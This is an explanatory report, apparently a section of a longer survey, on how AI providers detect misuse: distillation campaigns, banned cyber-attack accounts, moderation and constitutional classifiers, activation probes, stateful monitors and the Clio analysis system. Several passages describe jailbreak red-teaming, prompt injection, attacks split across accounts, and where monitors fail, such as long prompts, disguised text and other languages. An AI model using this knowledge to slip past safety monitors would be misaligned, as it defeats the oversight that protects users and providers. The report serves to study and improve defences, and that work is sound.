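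The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. It describes attackers increasingly moving from basic prompting to frameworks of several autonomous agents. Dividing the work among agents could make each request reveal less about the attack.

### Distillation, where the pattern matters most

A provider can't tell from a prompt whether someone will later use the answer to train another model. Such training, called distillation, is also a normal technique. Anthropic says leading AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but objects when competitors covertly distill Claude.

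In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The traffic came through Anthropic's API and cloud companies that offer Claude.

One prompt like those Anthropic saw asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data and complete reasoning. Many businesses could send such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

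The DeepSeek accounts also had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation, but the metadata of its requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic compared the timing of the MiniMax traffic with MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

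Innocent customers can show any one of these signs. A research group testing a model sends thousands of nearly identical prompts about one skill, and many developers switch to a new model on the day it comes out. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for all the signs together. Still, Anthropic does not say how many honest customers its distillation detectors flag.

By September, Anthropic had found more campaigns. It attributed the largest, which involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to Alibaba. Anthropic gives enough detail about four of the campaigns to estimate how busy each account was.

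| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, one relay | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |

Some accounts may not have been active throughout, so others were probably busier than these averages. Even so, one person might send six or thirteen exchanges in a morning. A per-account volume limit low enough to catch the Moonshot accounts would also catch a large share of honest customers.

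The Moonshot relay shows how little prompts alone may reveal. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as its own model's, and saved at least some of them for training. The prompts were therefore genuine user requests. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked whether a person under video surveillance was behaving abnormally. A surveillance classifier could have flagged that request correctly, but the account would have led to Moonshot's relay rather than to the user, who had no way of knowing that Anthropic was involved.

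Other distillation may leave no pattern. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records that intermediaries had kept of their users' exchanges, so the provider would have received only those users' ordinary requests.

Google (2026) reported frequent attempts at model extraction, its term for this kind of copying, by private companies all over the world, but the US government's accusations concern China. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026).

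Anthropic agrees with the officials about the technique but disagrees about permission and the fake accounts, which the officials' defence doesn't address. A provider can count the exchanges in its traffic, but to tell how much the Chinese companies gained from them, it would need to know how those companies trained their models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

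### A year of banned accounts

Individual cases can't show which signs are common. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for patterns in 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account did, extracted the techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

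Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malicious software, and nearly 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the person's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They chose addition because multiplying the three would give zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score measures how concerning an account is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

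Lateral movement was the strongest sign of a high risk score. The 54 accounts that used it averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts studied. This is partly because the scoring tends to give more points for impact to someone already inside a victim's network. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, yet several low-risk accounts had used more. The group stood out because it connected the steps so that the model could carry out much of the attack by itself.

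The interface was also a poor clue to an account's risk. Accounts that used only the chat app, only the API or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk scores. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, but this does not show that Claude Code attracts attackers, because that depends on how many innocent customers use it.

Every percentage in the study has the same gap, because the study has no comparison group of innocent accounts. For instance, about 67% of the banned accounts had developed malware, but many security firms' accounts might look similar.

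The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also included only accounts with enough detail to match against the catalogue, which over-represents people who left long, clear records.

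### How far to trust the cases

Anthropic states that the cases in its September report are not typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The report covers nine influence operations and six weapons cases, but because Anthropic chose cases this way, these counts don't show which kind of misuse is more common.

Case reports omit misuse that nobody noticed. Two of the nine influence cases began with outside tips, so Anthropic's own detectors had apparently not found them first. In WildChat, the overlap between two classifiers gave a rough estimate of how many toxic messages both had missed. A similar estimate for influence operations would require a list of operations that outsiders had compiled independently and a record of which ones Anthropic already knew about, and two tips are far too few for that.

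Case reports of disrupted misuse probably overrepresent careless people. Three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location when they opened accounts, then repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation. In its discussion of biology, Anthropic argues that openly stated malicious intent is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor. Signals drawn from such cases may work much less well against people who reveal only what their task requires.

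A ban is also weaker evidence of malice than it may appear. Anthropic says the researchers in its biology cases are working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. It banned two of them, who were studying venoms and toxins, because they used Claude from countries where it is not offered. Providers can apply location rules much more easily than they can judge a scientist's purpose, and a count of bans includes bans made on either ground.

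Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's attributions better than others. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". That is a fair complaint about the biology cases, where Anthropic withholds the countries, institutions and many of the scientific details, partly to protect the researchers. It is less fair about the influence cases, where Anthropic published lists of websites and accounts, and one post by Russia's Sputnik Africa matched Claude's output exactly. But a matching post shows only where the text appeared, and the evidence about who requested it usually lies in account records and metadata that only Anthropic holds. Anthropic's confidence in its attributions also varies. It links an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence, but has only low confidence that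 a contractor for Chinese state security ran another operation, which targeted Uyghurs in Syria.

The companies also have interests that could influence which cases they publish, though these interests don't make the cases false. In its February account of distillation, Anthropic argues for limits on chip exports to China, and in the biology section of its September report, it argues that providers need to retain data.

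Claims about the effects of misuse need particular care because they often come from the people running the operations. A Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia had a control panel that showed millions of views for a senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figure. The Russian operators in OpenAI's October report described their successes to a superior, whom they had good reason to impress.

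## How well detectors work when tested

Unlike case reports, controlled tests can measure how often detectors miss harmful requests, because researchers collect or write the requests themselves and label the harmful ones. The results depend on how closely the test requests resemble real traffic and on who decided what counts as harmful.

### Learning rare categories from real requests

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier behind an early version of OpenAI's moderation tool. The classifier scores text in five broad categories and gives separate scores for three severe kinds of text: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence.

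Rarity was a large part of the difficulty. In a sample of users' prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so people labelling 10,000 random prompts would find about four examples of the first and two of the second. OpenAI therefore chose what to label in repeated rounds:

1. Draw a large random sample of production requests, mask personal details and score each request with the latest version of the classifier.
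2. Pick requests in three ways at once: some at random, some with scores above a threshold, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. Combine the picks and adjust them by metadata so that large groups don't crowd out small ones. A group's weight grows with the square root of its size, so a group of 10,000 requests gets ten times the weight of a group of 100, not a hundred times.
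4. Have people label the result, retrain the classifier and start again.

The random picks keep ordinary traffic represented in the training data. They also offer the best chance of finding harmful requests that the classifier confidently scores as safe.

To test the method, the researchers started with 6,000 public examples and added about 2,000 production requests in each of three rounds. When they chose the requests at random, 3.4% contained something undesired, compared with about 40% when they used the method. The share of hateful threats rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, or from fewer than one per round on average to about 13. Every category was at least ten times as common in the labelled data as with random selection, and the classifier improved more in all of them.

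Training on public data alone worked badly. The researchers scored each version on production requests by the area under its precision-recall curve. This score runs from 0 to 1, and a classifier that guesses scores close to the share of requests that belong to the category. With 90,000 public examples, the score was 0.063 for self-harm and 0.417 for hate. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised these to 0.086 and 0.551, and adding 60,000 labelled production requests raised them to 0.621 and 0.843. The last step also made the training set larger, so some of the gain may have come from its size. But production requests were also much longer and often included worked examples for the model to imitate, while the public collections consisted largely of short texts from places such as Wikipedia and Twitter. The classifier had learned to give high hate scores to text containing a "#", probably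 because many of the hateful examples were tweets.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Requests for help with chemical or biological weapons are too rare for a provider to collect many real examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic generates examples instead. Its staff write a "constitution", a list of forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers on both kinds of subject, and other steps translate, reword or disguise them. Anthropic uses the results to train one classifier that checks the prompt and another that scores the answer word by word, so the system can stop an answer partway through. Additional harmless examples came from contractors, not from customers' traffic.

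Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none succeeded on all ten. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic in Claude's chat app, which made it impractical as a product.

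An improved version covered only chemical weapons. The researchers tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques they had kept out of its training data. The model blocked 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. On 5,000 random conversations from the chat app, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Broader rules caused many more false alarms. With the prototype's wider constitution, the improved method refused about 1.74% of the chat traffic. The rise in refusals was also more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so chemists would be affected more than the average suggests.

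The 95% figure is recall on attempts that the researchers built by combining known tricks. Real attackers might favour the few tricks that work. Nobody offered a bounty for breaking the improved version, although the researchers found that it blocked more of a sample of the earlier participants' prompts than the prototype did.

Others have adopted the approach. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier with published weights. Before generating any training data, its developers must specify in its constitution the legitimate uses on the permitted side of each boundary, such as journalism, victim support and defensive security work.

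Anthropic's successor system is designed mainly to be cheaper to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. Red-teamers, people paid to attack a system to find its faults, tried to get each design to answer eight weapons questions. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack method that got substantial answers to more than five of the eight.

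| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Production requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

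The last design ran for a month from 1 December 2025 as a shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring requests alongside the safeguards already in use. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic. Some of those flags may have been correct, so 0.05% is an upper limit on false alarms as a share of traffic. At 10 million requests a day, that flag rate would lead to 5,000 refusals, most of them mistaken if only 1 in 100,000 requests is misuse.

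The 0.05% refusal rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured on production requests with their own rebuild of the older design. The two middle designs refused even fewer. The paper also compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look nearly eightfold, but that older figure came from a different classifier and a small sample of chat conversations. The evidence for better protection is also thin. At the rebuilt system's rate, red-teamers would have found about four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be luck. The reduction in computation is much more certain.

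### Probes: reading the model's activity instead of its text

A text classifier is usually a second language model that has to process the whole conversation. A probe avoids most of that computation by using numbers the first model already produces as it processes each token. These numbers, called activations, represent information the model has extracted from the text so far. The probe multiplies them by weights learned from labelled examples and adds up the results to give a score. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a simple probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

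Only whoever runs the model can access its activations, so a developer whose model runs on a cloud company's computers would need that company to run the probe. Probes also tend to make different mistakes from text classifiers. In Anthropic's tests, the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers, and the probe and classifier together blocked more attacks than either did alone. This fits the statistical principle that a second check helps most when its errors are independent of the first check's errors.

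In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind tested how well probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with a language model instructed to do the same job. The table shows three of the sixteen detectors: Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, a simple probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt, and the design the researchers chose for further work.

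| Type of prompt | Gemini with instructions | Averaging probe | Chosen probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary coding | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 14.1% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Very long, harmless | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Very long | 6.1% | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Spread over several turns | 13.5% | 63.3% | 26.3% |
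| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 70.5% | 2.4% |
| Disguised by another model | 20.7% | 47.6% | 42.5% |

The averaging probe failed on long prompts because the harmful part had too little weight. An attack that takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt contributes about 0.01% of the average. The chosen probe instead computes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest. Using the highest score can cause false alarms, because a longer prompt has more harmless passages that might score highly. A different design, which kept the highest-scoring single tokens, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

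Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running Gemini with instructions. Having the probe decide the clear cases and Gemini the uncertain ones gave a lower error score than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

The error score depends on how the researchers weighted false alarms. When setting the thresholds, they counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question, because they considered occasional mistakes about security work acceptable but wanted almost none about other work. False alarms from the chosen probe would therefore be concentrated among security firms. The researchers say their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini, but that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the detector.

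Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI, which develops the Beam models, trained a probe to detect harm in agent transcripts, which are long and include tool calls as well as conversation. The probe has a running memory, so its score at each token also reflects earlier messages. To teach it where in a session harm occurs, they split more than 50,000 training transcripts into over a million short pieces, each labelled harmful or harmless. On new transcripts, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text. At the same setting, the probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless transcripts. With 64 people using the system at once, the probe reduced the number of words the model could produce per second by 0.6% when it had its own processor and by 4.8% when it shared one with the model.

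The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the same procedure produced the labels for both training and testing. In that procedure, a language model answered a long series of policy questions about each piece. The probe was trained on a million examples labelled this way, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. The researchers also left out pieces for which the procedure gave no clear answer, and those may well be the ones a human reviewer would find hardest.

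### Summarising first, then looking for patterns

All of these detectors reduce a request to a score, which is of little use when the harm lies in a pattern. In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Someone who asks it to click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The request is the same in both cases. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, explained how Anthropic watches for such patterns:

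1. A language model summarises each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted, anything that happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the language used.
2. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. It assigns a level of harm and cites the interactions that support its view.
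3. A member of staff reads the report. If it seems to describe a breach of the rules, they check the cited interactions and a random selection of the others.

The model has instructions to look for a list of harms and to report anything else that is clearly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which weren't on the list. The method can therefore help find new kinds of misuse as well as known ones, unlike a classifier trained on fixed categories.

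Anthropic's staff compared a varied set of the first-stage summaries with the originals. They judged that 96% of the summaries were accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. These figures measure only the summaries, and a report built on accurate, complete summaries can still misread the pattern. Sumers and colleagues say that the reports proved highly reliable and that they measured precision and recall against the reviewers' verdicts. They did not publish either figure, or the cost of having a language model read everything. Apart from the work of known red-teamers, the worst behaviour they found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. There may have been little misuse of a new feature, or the reports may have missed some.

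### Monitors that remember earlier requests

Several recent benchmarks measure how much a monitor gains by remembering earlier requests when someone spreads a harmful task over many requests or accounts.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that keeps a memory of each user's prompts. Simulated harmful users sent pieces of biology and security questions that safety-trained models refuse to answer, and simulated harmless users sent pieces of similar questions that the models do answer. A classifier scored every prompt, and the system stored the 30 most suspicious out of as many as 400. Another model read the stored prompts together and decided whether the user was misusing the service. Keeping the most suspicious prompts instead of the most recent ones stops a run of innocent requests from pushing older evidence out of memory.

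The researchers measured the gain from memory by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a harmless one. Random guessing would get 0.5. Memory raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model specially trained to recognise harmful prompts, so memory helps most when the model can reason about what it reads. False alarms still rose considerably when harmful prompts made up a smaller share of a user's requests.

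Pramod and colleagues compared monitors on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of agents at work. One of the benchmark's two tracks consists of decomposition attacks ("split tasks" in the table below). In the other, prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows it. The monitors here all used Gemma 4, and their recall was measured with false alarms capped at 10%, the benchmark's limit.

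| What the monitor reads and judges | Recall, split tasks | First flag at the right time, split tasks | Recall, hidden instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's latest message only | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| The whole history, judging what the tasks add up to | 96% | 17% | no usable setting |
| The whole history, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | nearly 100% |

Giving the monitor the history raised its recall on split tasks from 78% to 96%. The same monitor failed on hidden instructions, where its false-alarm rate never fell below 63%, because it was set up to detect a suspicious series of tasks and the user's tasks in those transcripts were innocent. Prompting the monitor to judge what the agent was doing lowered recall on split tasks by two percentage points but made it work on hidden instructions too.

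The timing column follows the benchmark's rule and counts a first flag only if it comes while the attack is under way. Most of the badly timed flags were early. The researchers examined 21 of these and found that many concerned preparations that did no harm in themselves. A provider that acted on such a flag would interrupt someone who had not yet done anything wrong, and in one of the 21 cases nothing harmful had appeared at all. Most of the monitors that judged actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of transcripts in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step. A provider looking for bad intentions might want those flags, but one trying to prevent harm would be using reviewers' time on requests the agent had already refused.

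Checking each message against earlier ones also takes more computing. If a monitor rereads the whole session each time a message arrives, a 70-message session requires 2,485 message readings instead of 70, although storing results from earlier readings can reduce the work.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for cases where the evidence is spread over thousands of accounts, which makes rereading everything impossible. An ordinary monitor first scores each request on its own. The system then represents the request's meaning as numbers and compares it with the centres of existing groups of similar requests, from any account. This is much quicker than comparing it with every past request, because there are only a few centres. The system adds the request to the nearest group, or starts a new group if none is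 close. Each group keeps its most suspicious members. When their combined scores pass a threshold, or when a single request looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they form one attack.

The researchers hid attacks from 50 security exercises among ordinary coding and web sessions. A standard monitor caught attacks spread across accounts only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack. The monitor with memory caught them about 30% earlier, often before the most harmful stages, and added almost no delay for 99% of requests. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks during two months of attempts to defeat it, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt on different accounts.

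The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The largest mixture had 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so misuse was about a thousand times as common as it would be at a rate of 1 in 100,000. The test also counted security exercises as forbidden and ordinary software work as allowed. On a real service, a class of security students working on the same exercise would send suspicious, closely related requests from many accounts, which is the pattern the monitor is designed to detect.

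### From the test to live traffic

A threshold chosen on one set of requests can refuse a very different share of another. Anthropic set two of its designs, the rebuilt 2025 system and the single classifier that reads prompt and answer together, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, the first refused 0.073% and the second 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, but two classifiers with equal false-alarm rates on a public dataset can still differ by nearly a factor of two on a provider's own traffic.

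Alfano and colleagues found a larger spread. At one fixed setting, their probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless transcripts in their main test, 5.7% of isolated harmless questions about security and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. A provider's false-alarm rate would therefore depend on its mix of customers.

Recall in tests is harder to generalise to real use because the attacks in a test are usually artificial. A single Gemma model wrote every agent message and tool result in the transcripts used by Pramod and colleagues, who warn that good scores are not evidence of how a detector would perform against a determined adversary. Alfano and colleagues had both artificial transcripts and deployment data, and the deployment data was harder at the same thresholds. In another test, they replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. The probe cut the share of all attempts that succeeded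 unnoticed from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacking program had never faced the probe and so could not adjust to it. Even so, for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours, at least one successful attack went unflagged.

A detector that does well on one kind of input may not do well on another. The same probe that led on agent transcripts lost its lead on isolated requests, where it caught 79% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 76% and flagged 2.9%. All the detectors in the study also became less accurate as more text came before the part being checked, though only 29 of the test transcripts were long enough to test this beyond 128,000 tokens.

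Unfamiliar languages are an older weakness. Only about 5% of the training examples that Markov and colleagues used were in languages other than English, and they had not rigorously tested the classifier on those languages because most of OpenAI's traffic was in English. Sharma and colleagues added machine translations to their training data, which should help with attacks that switch languages to avoid detection, but a translated English prompt may still differ from what a native speaker would write. A detector can also have high overall recall while missing much of the misuse in one language. If it caught 95% of English misuse and half of Korean misuse, its overall recall would still be about 90% if a tenth of the misuse were in Korean, roughly the share Sysdig found in stolen traffic.

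Monitors with a memory also need to know which requests belong together, and tests supply that information. The benchmark transcripts arrive complete and in order, but Anthropic could not reliably link separate API requests into one agent's session when it studied tool use. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues likewise assume that a provider can trace a user's requests to one stable identity. Unless an API customer labels its end users, the 30 most suspicious prompts on its account could come from 30 unrelated people, and the judge would treat them as one person's.

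## Studying traffic without reading it

Most of the detectors described so far start from a list of things to look for. To discover misuse that isn't on the list, a provider has to find out what people are asking its models, but much of what they ask is private and there is far too much of it for staff to read. Anthropic built a system called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to get around both problems. Language models read the conversations, and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain how the system works and report their tests of it in *Clio*.

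### How Clio works

Clio takes a sample of conversations through six steps:

1. Extract features, which Anthropic calls facets. A program counts simple things, such as the number of turns. A small language model answers questions such as "What is the user's overall request?" in at most two sentences, with instructions to leave out names, places, contact details and all other proper nouns.
2. Group similar conversations. Another model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. A standard method called k-means then places a chosen number of centres among these lists, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
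3. Name the groups. A larger language model reads 50 summaries from inside a group and 50 similar ones from just outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description that tell them apart.
4. Drop every group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. Check for private details. A model reads each description and removes the group if the description could identify a person or a small organisation, such as a business with 15 staff.
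6. Arrange the remaining groups in a hierarchy. A model proposes broader categories, merges duplicates and assigns each group to the best fit, until a few dozen categories at the top cover thousands at the bottom.

In one example from WildChat, someone asked for a caption for a video about small-business marketing. Clio put the conversation in a group about social media captions, which belonged to a broad category for digital marketing.

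Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, nearly all of it for the first step. At those 2024 prices, a provider could process 10 million such conversations a day for about $4,900.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

Anthropic's staff compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the inaccurate summaries were of long conversations on several subjects and left out some requests. In a separate check of 5,904 group assignments, about 3% of the conversations in an average group did not clearly belong there.

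The researchers tested most of the process together by having Claude write 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages, spread over 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and was almost equally accurate in every language. On a second set about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to write realistic harmful chats. Every topic in these tests was common, so the results are weak evidence of how Clio treats a topic that makes up 1 conversation in 100,000.

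For the privacy test, a language model rated text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of 5,000 real conversations scored 1 or 2. About 1.5% of the summaries produced in the first step scored that low, and no group description scored below 4. The rating model had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, many of which contained private details the researchers had invented.

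These results are good evidence about ordinary conversations. But language models both remove the private details and check that they are gone, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures could be correlated across steps. The test also didn't include anyone trying to make the system leak private details.

### Finding abuse and checking classifiers

Clio can reveal coordination that isn't visible in any single conversation. It found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts belonged to one automated operation and removed them. Another group came from accounts that used an identical, complicated prompt to start sexual role-play. A third investigation led to accounts reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations varied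 their text enough to evade a search for matching strings, but Clio grouped their conversations because the meaning was the same.

Anthropic also uses Clio when it thinks unforeseen problems are likely. After releasing the computer-use feature, it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used the feature. Before the 2024 US elections, a model picked out conversations about politics and voting, Clio grouped them, and staff looked for harms they had not anticipated. Most of the groups were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules prohibited at the time.

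Anthropic repeated the exercise for the 2026 midterms with 250,000 conversations from one week. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of conversations in the chat app contained requests that violated Anthropic's election rules. If that is a share of the whole sample, it is about five conversations. A model that wrongly flagged one conversation in 50,000 would produce the same figure even if there were no violations.

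Clio can also reveal other detectors' mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 chat conversations and had Claude score each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. They compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), and the researchers looked at the groups where the measures disagreed.

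| Groups the classifiers flagged too often | Groups the classifiers flagged too rarely |
| --- | --- |
| Advice on CVs and job applications, which are full of personal details | Translations of sexually explicit text |
| Programming questions related to security or networks | An "uncensored novel" with extreme sex and violence (60% flagged) |
| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters | Unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes (31% flagged) |

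This comparison can find a classifier's blind spot without an expensive random sample, because it shows reviewers which kinds of conversation to check. However, it assumes Claude's scores are correct. Claude's ranking agreed well with the human ranking on the 200 conversations that people also scored (a correlation of 0.84), but harm that both Claude and the classifier overlooked would not show up as a disagreement.

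Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the tool's descriptions sometimes also overstate harm. The tool's prompts slightly favour categories that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault even where there is none. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore recommends against using group sizes to measure how common a harm is.

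### Different rules for enforcement

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it turns off two of Clio's privacy protections, the minimum group size and the check for private details in group descriptions. Authorised staff can also trace the results back to individual accounts. To compensate, Anthropic lets only a small number of people see the results. In 2024, it took no automatic action against an account based on a Clio group alone, and designated reviewers looked at flagged conversations first.

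Tamkin and colleagues also keep the number of groups secret, because knowing it would help someone misusing the model work out how much coordinated activity they could carry out without it forming a group of its own.

In 2024, Anthropic also ran Clio on some of the API traffic customers sent directly to it, for safety investigations. It left out certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero data retention, and published none of the results. The Economic Index's descriptions of groups of API use came later and were for economic research. More recent reports on the tool don't show how much API traffic Anthropic now examines for misuse. The midterm figures cover the chat app, and the 2026 pilot with outside researchers excluded business and API customers.

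### Minimum sizes and noisy counts

Suppose 12 accounts are using a model to write fake parcel-delivery messages. If the system reports only groups of at least 25 accounts, it will either leave this group out of the results or merge it with a similar group and give a vaguer description.

A minimum group size is easy to explain but doesn't guarantee privacy. If a report gives the total and every category but one, a reader can find the missing number by subtraction. If a group of 24 accounts appears in the results only when a 25th joins, its appearance also reveals something about the new account, and someone who controls the other 24 would learn what that account was doing.

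Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. It requires some randomness in the calculation. Let M be the calculation, let x and x′ be any two datasets that differ by one record, and let E be any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely the presence of one record can make a result. The limit is a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.65 when ε is 0.5, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The second parameter, δ (delta), allows a tiny excess over that limit, and some methods set it to zero.

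A simple way to meet this condition is to add a random whole number to a count. If the chance of adding k is proportional to e^(−ε|k|), small changes are likely and large ones rare. With ε at 0.5 and one record per account, the published count for the 12 accounts would have a standard deviation of 2.8. It would be exactly 12 in 24% of runs, compared with 15% if one of the accounts had never existed. The ratio of the two chances is 1.65, as the formula allows, so a reader who sees "12" learns very little about whether any particular account was there.

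The noise must be larger if one account can affect the count more than once. If an account can raise the count by as much as five, the same guarantee requires noise with a standard deviation of about 14, which is larger than the count itself.

The noisy count also works only because the analyst chose the category beforehand. If software invents categories from the conversations, just listing "fake parcel-delivery messages" in a report reveals that someone was writing them. A differentially private method must then hide small groups too, and one such method does this by publishing a category only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold. With ε at 0.5 and δ at 1 in 100,000, the threshold is 21, and the group of 12 would appear in only about 0.4% of runs.

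### Urania: a version with a formal guarantee

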